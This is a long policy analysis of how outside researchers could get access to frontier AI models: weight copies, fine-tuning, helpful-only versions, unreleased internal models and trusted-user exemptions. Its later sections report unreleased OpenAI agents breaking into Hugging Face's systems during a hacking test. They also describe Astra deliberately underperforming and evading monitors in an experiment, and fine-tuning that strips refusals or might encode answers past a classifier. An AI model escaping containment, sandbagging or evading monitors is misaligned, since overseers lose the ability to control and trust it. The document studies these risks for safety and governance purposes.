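- **Running code on the company's machines.** The researchers write programs that work directly with the weights, but the weights stay where they are and only the results leave.
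- **Receiving selected readings.** The researchers send questions through an interface and get back certain internal numbers along with the answers. They never touch the weights.

A copy of the weights gives researchers the most freedom. They can try any method, keep their plans private, and continue studying the model after the company retires it. Researchers value a copy because the company cannot withdraw it, and this worries the company. Sharing the weights also creates an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data, which RAND lists as a common weakness. The wider debate over whether access should narrow as models improve includes the question of how much risk each additional holder adds.

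Running code on the company's machines preserves much of this freedom. The group could test a new way of detecting lies without waiting for the company to build it into a product. But a malicious program could hide pieces of the weights in its results, so the company would have to inspect the code and limit the output. The company would also learn what the researchers were looking for and could end the project at any time.

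Selected readings carry the least risk of theft, but the company decides in advance what researchers can see. The amount of data matters too. If a model had 100 layers, and each produced 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, the full activations for one token would take up 2 megabytes (100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes). For 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the group would receive 2 terabytes, as much data as the weights of the imaginary model above.

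A security system that looks for large transfers could not easily tell such a study from a theft. The same study would need only 20 gigabytes if the group asked for a single layer, or 2 megabytes if the company ran a lie detector on its own machines and sent back one score per token. Limits on outgoing data therefore favour narrow requests, but a researcher who doesn't yet know where to look may need a broad one.

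Small readings still carry some risk. RAND's list of attacks includes model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its responses, and distillation, in which the attacker trains another model to imitate it. RAND's experts agreed that they were very unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks were. A company could reduce the risk by limiting the number of requests and checking who makes them, as it can with ordinary API customers.

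### What the university group could ask for

The three frameworks neither forbid the group's request outright nor commit the companies to granting it. The table shows what each company has written about the three versions of the request, including the rules that would make it harder to grant.

| Version of the request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a copy | Not mentioned for researchers. Partners that host a model need equivalent security. | Left to OpenAI's discretion. It may vary the release of weights from one user to another. | Left to Google's discretion for open release. Not mentioned for a single group. |
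| Run code on the company's machines | Not mentioned. A second person must approve access to the weights. | Not mentioned. Access depends on role and need to know. | Not mentioned. At SL3 and above, controls may prevent anyone from having access alone. |
| Receive selected readings | Not mentioned. Limits on outgoing data could restrict large requests. | Not mentioned. | Not mentioned. Security measures may include hardened interfaces to unreleased weights. |

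Of the three companies, OpenAI comes closest to describing an arrangement in which a trusted researcher has a copy of the weights. Its list of possible safeguards against malicious users includes access conditions that vary by user, with "releasing weights" as an example. Under such conditions, OpenAI could give the weights to people it trusts and withhold them from everyone else. But the list is illustrative, and OpenAI does not commit to using everything on it. It would still have to reconcile sharing the weights with its strict limits on access to High models.

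Anthropic already has a procedure for running its models on other organisations' systems. Its ASL-3 measures require these partners to have equivalent security, including approval of code changes by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and tests by hired attackers. This suits a large cloud company, but a university group would struggle to comply, given that Anthropic was devoting 5.2% of its own workforce to security and related work when it introduced ASL-3.

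Google's framework doesn't mention research copies, but it lets Google consider, when assessing the risk of a deployment, that a small, private one may be much less dangerous than a public one. That could help the group argue for readings or supervised work on Google's machines. It would help less in arguing for a copy, because a single leak can make a private copy public.

Selected readings would be the easiest of the three versions for a company to grant without weakening its security. The frameworks contain detailed plans to stop people from stealing weights but no plan for letting outsiders see what happens inside a model. The companies use such evidence themselves. Anthropic, for example, plans to include mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments of Claude's tendencies. Outsiders who can only send queries cannot repeat that part of the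 assessment.

None of the best-known outside investigations is a clear precedent for running code on a model's weights or receiving readings of its internals. OpenAI's list of what it gave the UK AI Security Institute does not include weights, METR's work inside Anthropic targeted a monitoring system, and the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the main model.

The terms of evaluation agreements are rarely public, so some outsiders may have had deeper access to a model above a threshold than these cases show. Government institutes are the most likely to have had it, since testing in a classified setting may require a company to run its model on specially approved machines. A university group could not count on the same access and has no published example to cite when requesting it.

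## Fine-tuning and models without trained refusals

OpenAI and Google have sold fine-tuning to ordinary customers, and Anthropic has offered it through Amazon. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own servers, using the university group's examples, keeps control of the weights, so theft is a smaller worry than when the group has a copy. The greater worry is that fine-tuning can undo the safeguards the company trained into the model.

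### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding it for declining them, and rewarding it for complying teaches it to comply. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, for complying with unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model did as well as before on general tests. Earlier researchers had removed refusals with a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

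Fine-tuning can also make a model better at dangerous work. Wallace and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the training has a harmless purpose, such as improving general skill in science or cybersecurity. A company that checks a customer's training examples for harmful content could therefore miss the risk.

Fine-tuning the main model doesn't alter a classifier guard, which has its own weights, but it may make the guard less effective. For example, an attacker could try to train the main model to answer in a code that the guard doesn't recognise. A company that sells fine-tuning would have to test its guard against that kind of attack.

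### Why researchers want to fine-tune

Some researchers fine-tune a model to measure what it can do when it doesn't refuse, and others to give it a known flaw. For example, if a lie detector for AI models finds nothing in an ordinary model, either the model is honest or the detector doesn't work. Researchers can test the detector by training a model to lie about something specific and checking whether the detector flags the lies. The hidden-objective experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite used the same approach.

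The planted flaw need not be dangerous. A model that secretly favours one brand of car in its recommendations would be enough for many tests. But a detector that works on a small, old model may fail on a frontier model, so researchers want to plant flaws in the strongest models too.

OpenAI lists a similar test among its possible checks on safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions). Testers "can train an arbitrarily adversarial agent" and see whether the company's monitors catch most of its harmful actions. OpenAI does not say whether those testers could come from outside the company.

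### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues worked on a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few real attackers would have.

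For biology, the team removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it to browse the web while answering questions. The training material included public and internal biology datasets, and laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cyberattacks, the team trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The model had hacking tools and a web browser, but the team blocked sites that contained the solutions.

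They compared the results mainly with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both areas.

| Area | Test | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point above o3 |
| Biology | OpenAI's three other tests | Below o3 |
| Biology | Four tests from SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with browsing |
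| Cyberattacks | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Below o3, and no clear improvement on the original gpt-oss |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, the same as every other model tested |

Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser, neither of which mattered much for hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests. Even after training with the browser, the model found information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

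Outsiders supported the study, but OpenAI judged the results itself. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, ran its four tests jointly with OpenAI, and METR was among those who gave feedback. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning.

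That conclusion is well supported for cyberattacks, where the model failed the harder tests completely. In biology it depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3, because the two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get further. Because they did not fine-tune the rival open models, they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

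### What a refusal hides

Evaluators want a helpful-only model because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. One biology test asks for long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts.

The other tests did not have this problem, because their questions looked harmless. They covered steps an attacker would find difficult, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, without mentioning weapons. An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal from an ordinary model by asking such questions. Evaluators are most likely to underestimate a model when the questions are openly about causing harm, and the answers to those questions are also the most direct evidence of what an attacker could get from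 it.

An evaluator without a helpful-only model can try to get around refusals with jailbreaks and repeated attempts, as Wallace and colleagues did with other developers' models. This takes time, and when it fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the jailbreak was too weak. Incomplete answers are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes training a model to give "low-risk responses" instead of refusing, and an evaluator could easily mistake the resulting vague answers for a lack of ability.

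Testing a helpful-only model doesn't establish the most that an attacker could achieve, because further training on a dangerous subject may add to the model's abilities. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. A helpful-only model also can't be used to test how well the product's refusals work, so a thorough evaluator needs both versions. When the helpful-only version is tested, the company must also turn off the classifier guard, or it will block the answers that the model no longer refuses to give.

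OpenAI requires its own tests to approximate everything an attacker could extract from a model. The tests must use a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may have to be a separate model. This requirement does not oblige OpenAI to share that version, although it has given helpful-only models to the UK AI Security Institute. Google plans to test its models with suitable tools, computing power and "other augmentations", but does not mention removing refusals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention helpful-only models.

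### Publishing weights above High

Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss by fine-tuning it. Applying the same test to a High model would make it very hard to publish that model's weights. Its refusals would provide little protection, because anyone who downloaded the weights could train the refusals away.

OpenAI's framework describes three arguments that a High model is safe enough to release:

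- users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model;
- monitoring will stop or catch malicious users before they do too much harm;
- the people with access can be trusted.

Publishing the weights rules out the last two. The first would have to rely on something more robust than refusals, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the training data so that the model never learns it.

OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the datasets made no substantial difference, though a much larger reduction might.

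Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought safe releases would then need new methods, such as weights that resist training for certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. They also warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing open models, because a series of small steps could take open models to High without any single release looking like a significant advance.

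These problems are much smaller when the company fine-tunes a model on its own servers, because it can choose its customers, keep the guard running and shut down a version that turns out to be dangerous. A company could therefore reasonably refuse to publish a model's weights and still let selected researchers fine-tune it.

### The frameworks' wording on fine-tuning

Of the three frameworks, only OpenAI's deals with fine-tuning by customers. Under it, "enabling finetuning" on an existing model can require a new assessment if the model's Capabilities Report (its test results) or Safeguards Report (its risks and protections) would no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

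A version fine-tuned from a model below OpenAI's High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. OpenAI makes no such allowance for versions of a High model. But it lists "fine-tuning access" among the conditions it could vary by user, so it could let a trusted group fine-tune a High model while withholding the feature from the public.

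Google's commitment against "unauthorized modification" does not restrict a customer who uses Google's own tuning service. When Google trains a model further, it checks whether the new version has gained enough ability to need another full assessment, but its framework contains no equivalent check for versions that customers have tuned.

Under one of its exceptions, Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. That body also needs a safety case if the model has reached a CCL. A tuned version available to only one university group might qualify for the exception.

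Anthropic's current policy has no rule on fine-tuning by outsiders. It mentions modifying models only when discussing attackers and insiders who act without permission. The October 2024 version was more helpful to researchers because its ASL-3 rules allowed access controls and monitoring to replace the intensive jailbreak testing required for general release, if the model was for internal use, safety testing or sufficiently trusted users. Anthropic still plans to exempt some trusted users from its classifier guards, but that would not remove the model's trained refusals.

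### Which models customers can fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. When it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, OpenAI called this one of the features developers had requested most, and gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day for a limited period. The same announcement now carries a notice from May 2026 that the platform is winding down. OpenAI is doing this in stages:

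- On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new training jobs from its remaining customers.

The models available for fine-tuning were already old. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, developers reported in May that they could use supervised fine-tuning only on versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported that the shutdown would include fine-tuned versions. GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, is due to follow on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes it on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the resulting model, unless OpenAI agrees to keep that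 model running on dedicated capacity. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6.2 as the latest model.

Google still sells fine-tuning through its cloud service. Google Cloud says supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to bring its answers closer to the customer's examples. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) lists the models available in June, before Gemini 4: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash series. The "Pro" in the title is the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so customers could not tune the strongest Gemini 3 models.

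In an April forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a Google customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked when Gemini 3.1 Pro would be available for tuning. Another post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, cites a shutdown date of 17 October 2026 for 2.5 Pro. If Google kept to that date, the best remaining model on the June list would be a Flash model.

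Anthropic has offered the least. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that any customer of Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model. During an earlier trial, described in Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, customers had to request access and could train the model only on text. Shankaran, the founder of an AI company, writes that it was still the only Claude model open to fine-tuning in 2026. Anthropic has since removed it from its own API, according to a September check in the model guide *Claude Haiku 3*.

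| Company | Best model reported as open to fine-tuning in 2026 | Where | Public reason for excluding stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, depending on the method | OpenAI's platform, now closed to new customers | Newer models need less fine-tuning |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro or 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud | None found |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock | None found |

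OpenAI gave commercial reasons for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. It told developers in an email that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The quoted text does not mention safety. One developer on the forum suspected a shortage of computing power.

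Safety may still have played a part. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 and o4-mini before July 2025, when it first treated a model as High. Opening a High model to fine-tuning takes more work under its framework. OpenAI has not confirmed any connection.

The danger thresholds can't explain Anthropic's original restriction, because Amazon was already offering only the smallest Claude model for fine-tuning in November 2024, six months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to any model. The thresholds may be a reason newer models haven't been added since then. It is also unclear whether they influenced Google, which has not explained why its Flash models became available for tuning before its stronger ones.

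OpenAI's reason makes sense for a business that wants answers in a particular format, since a good prompt may now be enough. But a prompt can't replace fine-tuning for researchers who study how training changes a model, because it doesn't change the weights. These researchers were using a service that companies built for other customers, and they lose it when those customers no longer need it, however safe the model is.

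### The university group's chances

None of the three frameworks forbids the group from fine-tuning a model above a threshold. OpenAI decides at its own discretion, while Anthropic and Google do not mention such requests. The group can't buy fine-tuning from OpenAI because it has never fine-tuned a model there. It could probably tune a Gemini Flash model, and perhaps Claude 3 Haiku if Amazon still offers it. It would need a special arrangement to tune Google's or Anthropic's strongest model.

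An outside group's chances of getting access would depend on what it wanted to learn. If it only wanted to measure the model's full abilities, it could ask for supervised use of a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse, instead of permission to fine-tune. OpenAI already needs a version with almost no refusals for its own tests, so sharing it would take little extra training. The group would not learn how to make such a model, and the company could end its access at any time. Its members could still get dangerous answers, so the company would need to vet them and monitor their work.

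Planting a harmless flaw would be easier to justify. The company could inspect the training examples, do the training itself and keep the classifier guard on. It could then test whether the model still refused dangerous requests before letting the group use it, and delete the fine-tuned version when the study ended. This would fit OpenAI's provision for varying fine-tuning access between users and Anthropic's plan to maintain its classifier guards. It would also fit Google's exception for small groups of trusted testers if Google judged the risk low enough.

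A request to study how easily a model's refusals can be removed would be the hardest to grant. The researchers would have to remove the refusals to find out, and if they succeeded, they would have both a dangerous model and a method for making another. They can run this experiment on gpt-oss without asking anyone, but OpenAI judged that model to be below its High threshold.

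## Models that are used only inside the company

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but outsiders need the developer's invitation to test one that only its staff use. The university group asked to study a model during this period before release, which can last for months.

### What a model can do before release

A model used only inside the company can still speed up AI research, and that alone could take it past OpenAI's High threshold for AI research or Google's acceleration threshold. The model might already have helped to build its successor by the time an outside researcher could open an account to use it.

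Internal use also brings a model close to systems where it could do serious damage. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to come mostly from AI systems that major AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a system could interfere with the training of later models, or with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. OpenAI has a similar concern about hacking. If a model could act alone for long periods and evade OpenAI's monitoring, the company might lose its ability to track every other risk.

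Testing the released version later only partly makes up for this. Anthropic warns that a company's internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its products, so the model that staff used for months may have behaved differently from the one customers get.

### The companies' rules for internal use

OpenAI's main rule for internal use covers models that are High in cybersecurity. It requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, though OpenAI does not define "large-scale". The rules for biology and AI research are weaker. A model that is High only in biology needs misuse safeguards before external release, and one that is High only in AI research needs only security controls. At Critical, a model in any category needs safeguards during development.

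OpenAI lists five arguments that could show a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

- it can't carry out the harmful task on its own;
- it has good values and acts on them in new situations;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people or other AI systems will catch it in time;
- it has no access to the tools or connections it would need.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use. But it objects that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be in its safeguards. This criticism is fair. OpenAI suggests, for instance, that monitors should detect harmful behavior "with a high recall rate", meaning they should miss little of it, but gives no figure.

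When a model reaches one of Google's thresholds for AI research or misalignment, an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before any "high-risk" internal deployment. Google's examples of high-risk use are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. For its misuse thresholds, which include cyberattacks, Google requires this review only before external release. It argues that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of employees misusing the model.

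That argument covers dishonest employees, but not a model that hacks into other systems without being asked. Google's rules would require a review before internal use of such a model only if it had also reached a threshold for AI research or stealth and the planned use counted as high-risk. A routine cybersecurity test might not count as high-risk. Google also schedules its full capability assessment before a model's first external release, so it is less clear when it would assess a model used only internally.

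Anthropic relies more on publication. Its Risk Reports must cover an internal model if Anthropic judges that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed.

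The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, which may be long after staff begin using the model. Anthropic promises external review of certain Risk Reports, but not of these separate analyses.

| Company | Internal use that triggers a rule | What the company must do | What outsiders can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large-scale use of a model that is High in cybersecurity, or any development of a Critical model | Put safeguards in place | Published results for "major deployments", which may not include internal ones |
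| Google | High-risk use of a model over a threshold for AI research or misalignment | Review and accept the remaining risk first | Possibly nothing. Google aims to inform governments if a model over a CCL poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. |
| Anthropic | Use of a model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this | The analysis, and later a Risk Report with some redactions |

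These rules give outsiders documents at most. Anthropic's are the most useful, because they can alert researchers to a model they wouldn't otherwise know about. But a researcher who doubts the analysis can't query the model to check it.

Each company may still invite outside testers. OpenAI's framework covers deployments of important agents that it uses only internally, so its discretionary provision for independent testing could apply to them. The university group could mention this provision in its request, but could not insist that OpenAI apply it.

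### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test similar to ExploitBench, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the model that escaped was unreleased, and OpenAI was not monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do.

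OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its frontier models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities. It did not monitor all of the other runs in which a model could use tools. An evaluation to find out whether a model is dangerous could therefore receive less supervision than the model's everyday use.

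OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the models its customers used had better safeguards than the ones its own testers used.

OpenAI responded by pausing research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of the training for Astra, which had not been involved in the incident.

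OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a decoy target in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its product safeguards, tried to reach the decoy in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

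### Astra's path from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

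OpenAI promised that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test the model, and that it would recommend security controls to testing partners for their riskier work. These recommendations addressed a known weakness, since OpenAI's models had already reached the public internet during tests at two partners. They also meant that a suitable tester would need secure facilities as well as good researchers.

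The 7 August notice does not include the recommended controls, but OpenAI described its own requirements on 18 August. The company requires a strongly isolated environment for any work that runs code written by a model. It designed the network controls so that breaking into one part of the system would not by itself open a route to the internet.

The new monitoring has several stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token.
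2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.
3. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.
4. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Those teams should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A university group might be able to pay for that, but it couldn't run the first stage of the monitoring without access to the model's activations. If OpenAI expected the same level of monitoring from outside testers, it would have to host their tests or run the detectors for them.

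On 18 August, a significant number of OpenAI's own tasks involving Astra were also still paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which gave its safety researchers priority over colleagues working on capabilities. It did not say where outside testers came in this order.

OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, but initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

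By then, OpenAI had also changed how its own staff could use new versions of Astra. A version had to pass alignment tests, then go through a period of restricted use before it became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools and could page people to stop it.

These are substantial safeguards, but OpenAI found gaps in the monitoring in its own experiments. In one, the company told Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that could read only the model's written reasoning caught under 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which had the full record of the model's work, caught almost none of either model's.

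Monitors did much better when the model did something obviously harmful, and a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack on the decoy target. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules when nobody had told it to misbehave. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra hiding its abilities, which gives the company good reason to want testers who use other methods.

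OpenAI brought in the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and the security company Irregular to test Astra before release, according to the system card. The UK institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored when acting as an agent.

### Whether OpenAI followed its halt clause

The halt clause in OpenAI's framework applies until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI said that some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements, but much other work remained paused.

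OpenAI could argue that the instruction to halt applies only once a model has reached Critical. On 1 September it announced that its model had reached Critical and also judged the safeguards sufficient, so on this reading it never had to halt. The reading is plausible, but it would let a company avoid a halt by waiting to confirm the danger until its safeguards were ready.

The framework has a separate rule for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, and this rule would have covered Astra by 7 August. It requires extra safeguards during development, which OpenAI was adding, but it does not require a halt.

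OpenAI published a detailed summary of the safeguards it used for Astra, but withheld parts of the internal report that could help attackers. It did not set out a general standard for Critical safeguards in that summary or in its account of internal use. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it monitors all of Astra's work with tools, but not how much harmful behavior the monitors must catch before it may develop another Critical model.

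The halt clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish its standard, so the company may have written one internally. Outsiders can see what OpenAI did for Astra, but they can't tell whether it complied because they have no published standard to compare that with.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. It announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework, then released Astra while version 2 was still in force. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines on the safety documentation it thought companies should be required to have before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

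OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and includes a section on testing and monitoring models during internal deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 of the framework itself.

OpenAI had written only that it expected to make the revision, so it did not break a promise by missing it. It may also have had little warning, if Astra's abilities became clear over a few days in August. But for now, OpenAI's most detailed rules for Critical models are in announcements and a system card. It could probably change these rules more easily than rules in the framework, because the Safety Advisory Group has to review changes to the framework. The announcements also don't give outside researchers a right to early access.

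### Anthropic's pause on general release

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

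The pause on general release protects the public from models that Anthropic can't yet guard well enough. But it also prolongs the time in which most outsiders can't test them, because most evaluators have only an ordinary customer's access. The pause doesn't stop Anthropic's staff from using a finished model, and the more useful the model is for research, the bigger the effect their work with it could have during the delay.

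Anthropic must still publish an analysis if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But it must publish an analysis of a more capable model's chemical and biological weapons risks only when it deploys the model publicly. If it holds back a model because of weak misuse filters, its policy may not require it to tell the public how dangerous that model would be if misused.

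The 14-day wait could help outsiders more than the pause does. During those two weeks the model isn't yet speeding up capabilities research, so an outside tester could find a problem before the model had much influence on its successor. Two weeks is half the time considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice, but it is more than Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic could make the wait much more useful by giving testers access from the first day.

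### The university group's request for early access

None of the three frameworks forbids outside researchers from studying an unreleased model, but each leaves the decision to the company. In its notice about Astra, OpenAI promised testing only by government agencies and organisations of its choosing.

Google defines internal deployment as use by its employees, so sharing a model with the group would probably count as an external release. If the model had reached the CCL for cyberattacks, Google would then need a safety case before the group could start, although its own staff could use the model without one. Google's exception for small groups of trusted testers would not remove that requirement.

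Time would be a problem even if a company agreed. There were 18 full working days between OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August and the release on 3 September. A group that started on the first of those days would have had slightly less than the 20 days in the European code, and OpenAI would still have been moving its own work to safer environments. A university would probably need longer than that just to agree a contract and pass security checks, so it would have to arrange access before it knew which model it would study.

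The company might also change the model during the study. The group could ask to keep using one fixed version, then repeat its most important tests on the version the company plans to release. That would show whether a flaw remained and take much less time than starting again.

An easier option is to send the company a test. OpenAI did something similar with an academic collaborator, who provided unpublished laboratory measurements of how three newly studied bat coronaviruses enter cells. OpenAI asked Astra to predict these results, which it had not seen. Astra scored 0.42, well below the 0.75 that OpenAI had provisionally chosen as a warning level for Critical ability in biology.

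The academic contributed to a pre-release safety assessment by supplying data that could not have been in Astra's training material. OpenAI ran the test itself, so this kind of work doesn't require the company to share the model or a university to build a secure facility. The group could offer its own test on the same terms and ask the company to agree in advance to publish the score.

This would suit a group that already knew what it wanted to measure. It would be much less useful for finding an unexpected flaw, because researchers usually need to see a model's answers before deciding what to ask next. To look for such flaws, the group would need supervised use of the model on the company's own systems. If the company refused because of the launch, the group could ask for an older internal version after its successor came out. It would be too late to fix that version, but the group could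 find out whether it behaved differently from the model the company released.

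## Exemptions for trusted users

Once a company releases a model, the university group can use it like any other customer, with the misuse filters on. The group's fourth request is to query the model without those filters. Anthropic and OpenAI already relax some filters for vetted customers, mostly people who defend computer systems or work in biology.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos. If someone asks Fable to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), a classifier sends the request to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. Mythos answers the same request for users with the right approval.

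Because of the switch, a researcher who gives Fable a set of biology questions may partly be testing Opus, and has to separate the two models' answers before concluding anything about Fable. Anthropic's own benchmark scores for Fable 5.1 include tasks that Opus models completed after a filter intervened.

### The clauses behind the exemptions

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". Anthropic does not define trusted users in its policy or explain how it will vet them. The October 2024 exception to full jailbreak testing covered both safety testing and trusted users. The current clause mentions only trusted users, so safety researchers have to qualify as trusted users.

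Exemptions also give attackers another way to misuse a model. In a report on the risks that remained under ASL-3, Anthropic listed abuse of these exemptions among the ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon. It considered this unlikely given its safeguards.

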